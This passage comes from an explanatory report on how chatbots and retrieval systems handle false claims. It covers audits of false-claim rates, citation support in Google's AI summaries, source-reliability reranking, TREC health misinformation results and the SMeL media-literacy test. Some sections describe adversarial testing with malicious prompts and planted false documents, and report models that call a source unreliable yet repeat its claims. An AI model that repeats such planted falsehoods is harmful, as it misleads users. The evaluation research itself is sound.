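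Few figures are available for 2026. In January, 11 chatbots repeated false claims "more than 28%" of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The public summary of the next audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), lists the chatbots but gives no rate. The fall from 35% to about 28% is weak evidence of progress because it is smaller than the jump between July and August 2025.

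The difference between 28% in January and NPR's 6.7% in July doesn't show that chatbots improved in six months, because the tests differed. NPR used no malicious prompts, and its figure excludes muddled answers. Its stories were also up to seven months old, while NewsGuard tests claims that are still spreading. In its report for June 2025, NewsGuard blamed that month's poor results on reliable information that was "scarce or delayed". Similarly, Wack and colleagues found that models do better on stories that fact-checkers have already debunked, although Full Fact recorded some errors even after it had published its own fact-checks.

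### Ordinary questions about the news

Chatbots score much higher on questions that don't involve propaganda. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports from six regional services. The chatbots answered about 88% correctly, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. In a parallel test where the chatbots had to write their own answers, accuracy was 16–17% lower.

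Most of the mistakes began with the search. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7% it answered from a related source that contained different facts. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer. One question, from BBC Hindi, asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The article's figure was 7%, but a chatbot found the widely circulated figure of 10–12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%. The researchers used the BBC's figure as the answer key, so the example doesn't establish which figure is right, but it shows how a common figure can displace a less common one. The same could happen when a myth is more widespread than its correction.

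Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions, but between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) when the researchers added one false detail to each question. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 pointed out fewer (59%) but often found the correct facts anyway.

The same kind of product can score far worse under stricter judges. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated answers from four assistants and concluded that the assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. A journalist reading a full answer can object to anything in it, including an opinion that the chatbot presents as fact, whereas a multiple-choice question only measures whether the chatbot gets one fact right.

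### Which sources do chatbots cite?

A chatbot might find worse pages for someone who already believes a falsehood. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* with 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 on each of five topics: health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They asked about each claim in six ways, three as a fact-checker trying to verify it and three as a believer looking for confirmation. They used the chatbots' ordinary websites with search switched on, and rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that scores the reliability of news outlets.

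| Assistant | Low-credibility sources, asked as fact-checker | Low-credibility sources, asked as believer | Conversations citing a disinformation site | Claims that a cited source supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 1.8% | 2.7% | 14% | 83% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 1.9% | 2.2% | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 0.8% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74% |

The believer's wording had little effect on the sources. The largest difference, for GPT-4o, was less than one percentage point and could be due to chance. Although disinformation sites made up a low percentage of the sources, ChatGPT cited so many pages (an average of 14 per conversation for GPT-4o and 20 for GPT-5) that about one conversation in seven included such a site.

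Citing such a site is not always a mistake. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, for example, most answers that cited the Pravda network did not use it to support the false claim. Qwen Chat had a more serious problem. It seldom cited unreliable sources, but when it did, about 60% of the answer's factual claims rested on them.

When GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode, the share of its cited sources that were credible rose from 69.8% to 85.8%. But it switched automatically, and in only 58 of 600 conversations, so those questions may have had better sources available.

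These results are probably close to a best case, because fact-checkers had already written about every claim. Nine in ten ChatGPT conversations cited at least one fact-checking site. Vykopal and colleagues reworded the claims to make it harder for the chatbots to find the exact articles the claims came from, but other fact-checks remained available.

They also didn't score whether the answers were true, and good sources don't guarantee that. Perplexity cited the most credible sources of the four, yet it had the second-highest rate of false claims (47%) in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. The tests used different questions, and NewsGuard's included malicious ones, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a chatbot's ranking on one measure is a poor guide to its ranking on the other.

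### Support from a source is not truth

An answer is supported if the pages it cites make the same claim. A supported answer can still be false, as GopherCite's answer about Red Bull showed, and checking citations would miss the error. Checking citations would also flag a true answer as unsupported if, for example, a chatbot correctly explained that people use virtually all of their brains but linked to an article about memory that never mentions the question.

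The largest check of this kind covers Google's AI summaries. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 summaries by running trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 separate claims and to compare each claim with the pages cited in the same summary. About one claim in nine (11.0%) lacked support:

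- 7.0% of the claims appeared in none of the cited pages.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page.
- 1.4% concerned something on which the cited pages disagreed.

This comes to an average of 1.4 unsupported claims per summary, although 42% of the summaries had none.

The true rate could be lower. The researchers didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also looked wrong because the cited page had changed by the time the researchers saved it. Google responded to NPR that summaries sometimes draw on several pages and on additional searches that the user doesn't see. The use of several pages explains little, since Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages that the summary cited. The additional searches may explain why a claim had no supporting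 citation, but they don't help a reader who wants to check it.

Agnoli and colleagues examined Google's summaries on health questions in September 2026 and estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 94.8% of health claims.

The two teams measured different things. Xu and colleagues used short, popular searches, and at most 74 of their summaries were about health. Agnoli and colleagues used questions that averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation in detail, so matching pages were harder to find. They also compared each statement only with the pages cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the summary. Agnoli and colleagues used software that was stricter than human readers, and they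 could correct for that only approximately.

The teams also disagree about source quality, but much of the difference comes from which links they used for comparison. Agnoli and colleagues found that the summaries' sources were slightly worse than the top five links on most measures. Xu and colleagues used credibility ratings of whole websites and found that the summaries' sources scored higher than the full first page, where half the links went to social media and video sites, but slightly lower than the top three links. A user who reads only the first few links would therefore see sources at least as credible as the summary's.

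Neither team found that better sources led to better-supported claims or more accurate answers. Xu and colleagues report that the quality of sources was largely independent of how well they supported the claims. In the health audit, a summary's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it.

### From fresh propaganda to old myths

None of these audits scored the truth of answers about long-standing popular myths. Vykopal and colleagues chose the closest claims, favouring falsehoods that have persisted or keep returning, but they examined the answers' sources and support instead of their truth. NPR and NewsGuard scored the truth of answers, but they tested claims that were only weeks or months old.

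Chatbots should handle famous myths more easily than fresh propaganda, because the web and the models' training text already contain plenty of refutations. In the citation study, health, the topic with the most old myths, had some of the best results. At most 1.3% of any assistant's sources on health had low credibility, compared with up to 4.6% on the war in Ukraine.

The health figure may be less reassuring than it looks, because the ratings apply to whole websites, and reputable sites can repeat popular myths. If a chatbot cited a university page that repeated the 10% figure, an audit like the citation study would count the source as credible and the claim as supported, even though the claim is false.

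The chatbots did well on the leading question about the monastery attack, but they may not do as well on the teacher's question about the supposedly idle 90% of students' brains. A search for the attack would have found news reports naming Russia, while a search for brain exercises is more likely to find sales pages.

For health advice, the best available figures come from Agnoli and colleagues, who had GPT-4.1 grade Google's summaries against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. They could lose points for failing to express uncertainty as well as for false statements, so the score doesn't show how many answers were false. For a more direct measure, physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid on some questions, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions made such a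 claim. The questions were realistic health queries rather than a list of myths, so these claims include plain mistakes as well as popular misconceptions.

Google's summary was also more likely to cite no sources for questions that the researchers classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies (17.6%), than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

At least one unsupported statement in the audit resembles an old myth. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and Google's summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages said to do. Many people believe this is necessary after any knock to the head, although doctors now generally let a child who seems well go to sleep. The model may have drawn the advice from its training text, in which case the answer repeated the misconception even though the search had found pages without it.

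## Can search rank reliable pages higher?

A search system could rank reliable pages higher before the language model reads any of them. It needs a score for each source, which can come from people's ratings, links, or checks of how often the source's claims are true. In tests, source scores alone have usually improved search results modestly. Much larger gains have come from systems that had the correct answer, or a good prediction of it, and promoted the pages that agreed with it.

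### Rating websites by hand

The simplest method gives each type of source a fixed weight. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, rank pages by

score = similarity to the query × weight.

The source weights include 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated pages. Suppose a search about the brain finds an AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.9, which repeats the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and a research paper with a similarity of 0.5. Multiplying each similarity by the source's weight gives the page a score of 0.27 and the paper 0.475, so the paper ranks first.

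Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested this on ten queries and 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. The share of on-topic documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But the number of top-five places held by misleading documents fell only from 16 to 14 out of 50, and on two queries it rose from one to two. The test also favoured the method, because every misleading document had a low-weight label. Among these, the ones with more reputable labels were harder to suppress.

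Other systems use ratings of individual websites. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched Google for claims that fact-checkers had already assessed and kept 611 for which GPT-4 judged that the results disagreed. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency took opposite sides, and Media Bias/Fact Check rates Mehr as untrustworthy, so using the ratings leads to the right answer in this case.

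Ge and colleagues tried removing pages from low-rated sites, adding a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, and showing the model information about each source. They report significantly better answers when they used source credibility effectively. However, Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable, so a filter based on its ratings would miss most of them. The study's human annotators were also trusting, rating 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral.

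Popular myths are a harder case because respected publishers repeat them. In 1964, The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese without calling the police. Psychology textbooks repeated the story for decades, but in 2016 the newspaper acknowledged that its article had grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses. Biology textbooks long printed a map of the tongue with separate areas for sweet, salty, sour and bitter, although every area with taste buds can detect all four. Ratings would move these publishers' pages up even when they repeat a myth. With the weights above, a newspaper article that repeats the brain myth would outrank a neurologist's blog post that refutes it, if both matched the query equally well.

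Ratings can also push new or obscure sources down the rankings. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give unknown sources a weight of 0.35, less than they give posts by ordinary users. When Media Bias/Fact Check had no rating for a source, Ge and colleagues had a language model search for information about the publisher and summarize it, then had a second model turn the summary into a score. This method helps only if somebody has written about the publisher.

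Someone also has to choose the ratings. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set their weights by judgement. On four of the queries, 80% of the top five documents were on topic with the original weights, compared with 55% when they put the weights closer together and 50% with no weights.

### Estimating reliability from the claims

Link-based scores don't need hand-made ratings. PageRank, the best-known one, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. But popular pages aren't necessarily accurate. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, found that 14 of the 15 gossip websites it looked at had PageRank scores in the top 15% of all sites.

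Dong and colleagues instead scored sources by the truth of their claims. Their method belongs to truth discovery, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe as combining conflicting information by estimating the reliability of each source. The difficulty is that a system needs to know which claims are true to score the sources, and needs to know which sources are reliable to judge the claims. The usual solution is to start with a guess and improve it:

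1. Give every source the same reliability, such as 0.8.
2. For each question, use the sources' reliabilities to calculate the probability of each answer.
3. Set each source's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 2 assumes that a source with reliability r gives the true answer with probability r, and each of n possible wrong answers with probability

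(1 − r) / n.

A yes-or-no question has one wrong answer, so n is 1 and the calculation is the same weighted vote as for pages that disagree. With more possible answers, agreement is much stronger evidence. If r is 0.8 and there are ten wrong answers, a source gives any particular one 2% of the time, so two independent sources both give it 0.04% of the time. This assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which suits birthdays but not popular myths, where most sources that are wrong give the same answer.

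Dong and colleagues also tried a version that uses the wrong answers' actual frequencies. It performed about as well as the original in their simpler model but worse in their full model, where they had not yet found a way to combine it with another improvement.

### Three blogs and a neurologist

Suppose a system applies these steps to four websites, three teaching blogs and one run by a neurologist. They take positions on three claims.

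| Claim | Each teaching blog | Neurologist | Estimated probability, first round | Estimated probability, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use only 10% of their brains (false) | True | False | 94.1% | Over 99.9% |
| Pupils learn better when lessons match their "learning style" (false) | True | False | 94.1% | Over 99.9% |
| The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest (true) | True | True | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

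With a reliability of 0.8, each source's vote changes the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4. From even odds, three votes for the brain myth and one against give 4³/4, or 16 to 1 in favour, which is a probability of 94.1%. Each blog's new reliability is the average of 94.1%, 94.1% and 99.6%, or about 0.96. The neurologist's is the average of 5.9%, 5.9% and 99.6%, or about 0.37.

In the second round, the neurologist's estimated reliability is below 0.5, so the system treats the neurologist's denial of the myth as evidence for it. The odds in favour of the myth rise to more than 22,000 to 1. The blogs end up with an estimated reliability close to 1 and the neurologist with about a third, although only the neurologist got all three claims right.

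Now suppose the system first scores the four sites on ten other questions about the brain and learning, to which it has the correct answers. Each blog gets six right and the neurologist gets nine. If the system keeps these scores fixed, the odds for the brain myth are

(0.6/0.4)³ ÷ (0.9/0.1) = 3.375 ÷ 9 = 0.375,

or about 2.7 to 1 against.

This result is fragile. If each blog had got seven test questions right, the odds would be 1.4 to 1 in favour of the myth. The test questions must also resemble the later ones. If the test had been about capital cities and all four sites had got nine right, the odds would be 81 to 1 in favour of the myth. The calculation also treats the blogs as independent.

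### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong and colleagues applied truth discovery to 2.8 billion statements that Google's software had extracted from more than two billion web pages, each in a form such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The software often misread the pages, and these errors were far more common than false statements on the pages themselves. In the paper's example, five extraction programs read eight pages and report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, although four of the pages say USA and only two say Kenya. Knowledge-Based Trust therefore estimates how accurate each program is as well as how reliable each source is.

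Known answers also helped here. In one version, Dong and colleagues replaced the starting value of 0.8 with each source's record on facts in Freebase, a large public database. The average squared error of the estimated probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the answers they used to measure that error, so the figures may overstate the improvement.

The resulting scores had almost no relationship with PageRank. All 15 gossip sites had trust scores in the bottom half. The researchers also checked 100 randomly chosen sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method can therefore promote accurate sites that few people link to. But it needs enough statements from a site to judge the site's accuracy. Only 5.6 million of the 26 million websites had at least five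 statements that the system had, by its own estimate, read correctly, so a new site with one excellent page about the brain would probably have no useful score.

A site can also earn a high score from facts that have little to do with the user's question, so the score doesn't show that the site is reliable on that question. Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because too many of their sampled facts were trivial. Dong and colleagues give the example of a Hindi film website where most of the facts are that a film is in Hindi.

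A search engine could instead score each source separately by subject. Knowledge-Based Trust can already do something similar by treating each kind of fact on a website as a separate source. But each score then rests on less evidence. If a site gets 80 of 100 claims right, a 95% confidence interval for its reliability runs from about 71% to 87%. If only five of those claims concern the brain and four are right, the interval for that subject runs from about 38% to 96%.

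### How TREC judges helpful and harmful pages

The TREC Health Misinformation Track tested whether search systems could rank correct pages above incorrect ones. Several of the health experiments used its questions. In the 2021 edition, teams searched more than a billion web pages for answers to 50 questions, half about treatments that work and half about treatments that don't (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*).

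Assessors judged each page's usefulness, credibility and support for the treatment without referring to the official answer. The organisers then compared each page's stance with that answer and made two ideal rankings. The helpful ranking lists correct pages in order of credibility, followed by neutral ones. The harmful ranking lists only incorrect pages, also in order of credibility, presumably because readers are more likely to believe the credible ones. The track therefore counts an error on a respected website as the most harmful result, whereas using a domain rating would move that page up.

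To compare a system's results with an ideal ranking, the track uses a measure called compatibility, which Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, calculate as

compatibility = (1 − p) Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · (pages that the two top-i lists share) / i.

The sum runs over positions i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The constant p is between 0 and 1, and a lower value puts more weight on the top of the list.

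Suppose p is 0.9 and the ideal helpful ranking starts with pages A, B and C, but the system returns a page repeating the myth, then A, then B. The two rankings share no pages at depth one, one of two at depth two, and two of three at depth three. The first three positions therefore contribute 0.1 × 0 + 0.09 × 1/2 + 0.081 × 2/3, or about 0.10, compared with 0.27 for a perfect match. If several ideal orders are equally good, the measure uses the one closest to the system's ranking.

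The final score is compatibility with the helpful ranking minus compatibility with the harmful one, so a system can't score well just by avoiding harmful pages. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) describes an entry that returned almost no harmful information but also almost no helpful information, and received a negative score.

### Vera and the 2021 results

In *Vera* (2021), Pradeep, Ma and colleagues found that training a system to rank pages by relevance can also lead it to promote misinformation. They therefore added a second model, trained on earlier TREC judgements, that estimates what answer each page gives. If the correct answer is yes, the system ranks pages by

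score = λ · relevance + (1 − λ)(t − f),

where t and f are the probabilities that the second model gives to "true" and "false" for that page, and λ sets the balance between relevance and correctness. If the correct answer is no, the system uses f − t instead. At TREC 2020, the best Vera entry scored 68% higher than the second-best entry on the main measure.

The table gives 2021 results for the 32 questions the organisers could score. They left out 15 questions that assessors had no time to judge and three with no harmful pages.

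| Method | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |
| BM25, then re-ranking by relevance | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| BM25 on a collection of more credible pages | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| Ranking by usefulness, support and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.042 |
| People searching with the correct answer | 0.264 | 0.055 | 0.208 |
| Vera with the correct answer | 0.297 | 0.038 | 0.259 |

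Keyword search alone produced results closer to the harmful ranking than to the helpful one. Re-ranking by relevance improved the helpful score but also slightly increased the harmful one. The two methods that used credibility reduced harmful results, but their overall scores were no better than the relevance method's. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) also reports that re-ranking by credibility reduced harmful results, and that re-ranking the top 200 pages reduced them more than re-ranking the top 100.

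Vera did far better than any of these methods and even beat people who had searched for correct pages. But it had the official answer, which an ordinary search engine wouldn't have.

### When the system has to predict the answer

In 2022, the track stopped supplying the answers. In *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, Pradeep and Lin (2024) had GPT-3 predict them without search, and it got 86% of the 50 questions right. When Vera predicted each answer from the positions of the top 50 pages, it got 68% right. It answered yes to 48% of the questions whose correct answer was no, which fits the lean towards "yes" that earlier studies found in health search results. Combining the two methods gave 88%, one more correct answer than GPT-3 alone.

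After the competition, Pradeep and Lin also tested GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. It got 94% right, the same as people who had looked up the answers by hand.

The rankings improved as the predictions got better. The difference between the helpful and harmful scores was 0.090 with re-ranking by relevance alone, 0.222 with Vera and GPT-3's predictions, 0.264 with GPT-4's, and 0.281 with the official answers. Scoring each page's claim worked even without an official answer, and it could lower the rank of a respected website that was wrong.

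When the prediction is wrong, the method promotes misinformation about as effectively as it promotes correct pages when the prediction is right. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, lists some of Pradeep and Lin's entries with the label "neg". Those entries' predictions were right only 14% of the time, so the team had apparently reversed GPT-3's answers. When Vera ranked pages only by whether they agreed with the prediction, the reversal lowered the helpful score from 0.292 to 0.109 and raised the harmful score from 0.097 to 0.279.

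This is a serious problem for imitative falsehoods. If a model's closed-book answer is that people use 10% of their brains, a system that ranks pages by that answer will rank debunking pages lower, and the model will then read mostly pages that repeat the myth. Retrieval could add citations to the wrong answer but would be unlikely to correct it. At 94% accuracy, this would happen on three of the 50 questions, the ones where retrieval is most needed.

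### Learning which websites to trust

Zhang, Vakili Tahami and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Trustworthy Web Sources to Derive Correct Answers and Reduce Health Misinformation*, predicted answers without relying on what a language model learned in training. They used health questions with known answers to learn which websites to trust, then used those websites to predict the answers to the 2021 TREC questions, and got 76% right. Promoting pages that agreed with these predictions gave a score of 0.129, which is three times the best automatic score from 2021 and half of what Vera achieved with the official answers.

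The method was less accurate on a wider range of questions. The earlier questions all asked whether a treatment helps with a condition, but the 2022 set also included questions such as whether cell phones cause cancer. In *UWaterlooMDS at the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, Vakili Tahami, Zhang and Smucker report that two slightly modified versions of the original method got 54% and 56% right, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to between 64% and 70% when they used a better model to choose the relevant passage from each page. Some of the drop therefore came from how the system read the pages, and the website scores may have been sound.

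They also told a newer model each website's name and whether the site had a HONcode certificate, which a non-profit awarded to health sites that followed its code of conduct. This helped only slightly on data from earlier years.

### Source scores in newer retrieval-augmented systems

Recent systems for language models also estimate reliability instead of using fixed ratings. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) gives more weight to answers from reliable sources, which works better than a simple majority vote if the reliability estimates are good. A source in this system can be as small as one social media account. A neurologist who posts on an unreliable platform could then score higher than the platform, though the system would need enough of the neurologist's posts to estimate that score.

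*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates each source's score from user feedback. Sources gain points for contributing to correct answers and lose them for contributing to errors. This makes sense when users can tell whether an answer is right, but many can't when the question involves a popular myth. If most users believed the brain myth, as most of the Ecuadorian university teachers did, their feedback would probably lower the neurologist's score and raise the blogs' scores.

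*ReliableRAG* (2026) tests a system by adding three false documents to each question, all supporting the same wrong answer. In one version, every genuine document comes from Wikipedia and has a credibility score of 10, while every false one has a score of 1. In the other, a language model assigns the scores. The first version shows how well the system could do with ideal scores, but no credible source in it repeats the error. To represent a popular myth, some of the false documents would also need a score of 10.

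## Can the model itself weigh sources by reliability?

A search system can also pass on every relevant page, reliable or not, and leave the language model to weigh them. The model then needs each page's web address or a credibility label. Most models can identify the more reliable of two sources, but in experiments they often repeat claims from a source they have just rated unreliable. Several methods make models give more weight to reliability, but researchers have tested them mainly on false documents they planted themselves, and not on popular myths that reputable sources repeat.

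### The SMeL Test

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measured the "media literacy" of language models. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could answer from memory. The documents imitated seven sources, listed here in roughly descending order of reliability: Encyclopaedia Britannica, The New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction website, and rambling text by an unknown author. The prompt named each document's source, included some irrelevant web pages, and told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources.

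There were three tasks:

- Ignoring a dubious source: the only document that answers the question comes from 4chan, fan fiction or an unknown author. The model should reply that it doesn't know.
- Resolving a contradiction: a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, such as an agency budget of $11 billion or $9.5 billion. The model should give the reliable document's figure, and giving both figures or neither counts as an error.
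- Writing a summary: a reliable and an unreliable document contain different facts, and the model should leave out the unreliable document's fact.

The table shows error rates when the unreliable document was by an unknown author and the reliable document, if present, was in the style of Britannica.

| Model | Ignoring a dubious source | Resolving a contradiction | Writing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
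| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

The models did worst when the dubious document was their only source, as in a data void. The lowest error rate on that task was Gemini's 37.3% with 4chan, and its rate with fan fiction was 71.3%. The scoring is strict, since a user might prefer the figure with a warning about its source to no answer.

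Models made far fewer errors when a better document contradicted the dubious one. A search about the brain myth should give the model this easier case if it finds at least one good page.

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models did much better than other models on all three tasks, but their figures clearly support this only for contradictions. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were no better than GPT-4o at ignoring a dubious source, and o3's summaries contained about twice as many errors as GPT-4o's in the comparison above. Model size made little consistent difference within a family. On contradictions, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 arguably did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one.

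All the models also used Reddit more readily than the other unreliable sources. When the two documents imitated Britannica and Reddit, even Gemini's summaries included the Reddit fact 57.3% of the time. Some of this preference may be reasonable, because Reddit posts are often right, while fan fiction isn't meant to be factual.

### Naming the better source without using it

All the models could identify the better sources when asked directly, so an inability to judge sources doesn't explain their errors. In one example, Gemini's written reasoning included a warning that a document was fan fiction and not a factual source. A few steps later, it drafted a sentence about grants that only the fan fiction supported, and its final summary included the fictional "Climate Resilience Grant Program". Ahdritz and Kleiman report that such warnings often faded as Gemini's reasoning went on.

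They found a similar gap with real news. They paired 413 articles from unreliable websites with Reuters articles on the same events, and inserted a trivial detail that differed between the two, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini declined to answer 22% of the time. When they asked it to explain, it typically replied that the documents conflicted and that Reuters was more trustworthy, but it still didn't give the Reuters answer.

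Error rates were higher with these articles than with the synthetic documents (24.0% versus 9.3% for Gemini, and 28.8% versus 20.3% for GPT-4o). Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the model can rely less on style here because two news articles resemble each other more than an encyclopedia entry resembles a 4chan post. A university page that repeats the brain myth may look exactly like one that corrects it.

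They attribute the gap to models learning from huge numbers of documents without source labels and seldom seeing two documents on the same subject together. They suggest including web addresses in the training text.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In 2026, Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested GPT-6 Sol on invented disputes between sources, and it consistently followed the source with the better record. However, they told the model about the sources' past accuracy, which search results don't include.

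The SMeL Test also treats the more reputable source as correct by definition. If a newspaper repeated the brain myth and a forum post corrected it, a model that had learned to pass the test would repeat the myth.

### Preferences without instructions

Models favour some kinds of source even when nobody asks them to. Schuster and colleagues, whose experiments on repeated tables appeared earlier, first measured how much a source's name alone changes a model's answer. They gave the same 13 models two tables that disagreed about a single fact. The preference for one source over another is

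P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources).

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when the tables have no sources, and 62% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports the alternative. The model's preference for the agency is then 12 percentage points.

Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Overall, the order was government, then newspapers, then the other two. Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An academic title had only a weak effect.

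Like fixed ratings of websites, these preferences could lead a model to favour a newspaper that repeats the brain myth over a neurologist's personal post that denies it, and the neurologist's title would do little to offset this. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend any fixed order of sources and point out that an individual can be more credible than an institution.

Like Ahdritz and Kleiman, they found that models' stated judgements differ from their behaviour. They asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, for 195 combinations of model and source type. In 139 of these, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, it went in the opposite direction.

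The tables gave no way to tell which answer was right, so declining to choose would have been sensible. But when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it a low probability, and naming the sources usually made little difference.

As the earlier experiments showed, repetition overturned the preference for government agencies. It did so for most models even when the repeated table had no source. The training that reduced this effect taught a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. A smaller part of the training kept the copy's other answers close to the original's.

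Researchers trained a model with only newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media users with a prompt to consider credibility. Repeating a table shifted the original model's preference by 33.2 points, but the trained model's by only 7.2. The repeated tables were identical, so the result doesn't show whether the training would help with a myth that many pages express in different words.

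### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers can also influence how a model treats sources by training it to behave in certain ways. OpenAI sets out its aims in its Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain. The rewrite also dropped much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

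Honesty about uncertainty would help when the only evidence is a dubious page, because the model should then say that the evidence is doubtful. It helps less when two pages disagree about the brain, because a model can truthfully say it is uncertain without working out which page to believe.

### Training on credibility labels

One way to close the gap between recognising a good source and using it is to train the model on labelled documents. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, created about 15,000 training examples in four steps:

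1. They collected questions with known answers, together with retrieved documents or single sentences.
2. A search model scored each document or sentence for relevance, and they converted the scores into labels of high, medium or low credibility.
3. GPT-3.5 received the labelled documents and the right answer, and wrote an explanation that used the labels to reach that answer.
4. They trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to write such explanations from the question and the labelled documents.

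The training labels thus measured relevance and not truth. The models learned to pay attention to a label, whatever it stood for.

For testing, Pan and colleagues also took account of a document's age and source. They gave each document a relevance level R and a source level S, both from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and calculated

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S),

where T is the document's age when the user asks the question and the brackets mean rounding down. A highly relevant page from a highly reliable source scores 3 when new, but 2 once its age passes the threshold. This suits news. For the brain myth, it would penalise a neurologist's old article, although the evidence has not changed.

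The misinformation test used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes, each with one real article. Pan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Qwen to write fake news supporting wrong answers. The real articles received a high source level and the fakes a low one. The table shows accuracy when three quarters of the documents were fake.

| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 23.1% | 40.8% |
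| Llama 2 70B | 43.0% | 27.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on the same questions without labels | 32.9% | 38.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with labels | Not tested | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B, trained with labels | Not tested | 61.3% |

Labels alone helped ChatGPT considerably but made Llama 2 70B much less accurate. Training with labels and explanations raised the small Llama model's score from 21.3% to 44.2%, but training on the same questions without them raised it to 38.3%, so the labels and explanations account for only about six of the 23 points. Mistral improved more, but Pan and colleagues did not run the same comparison for it.

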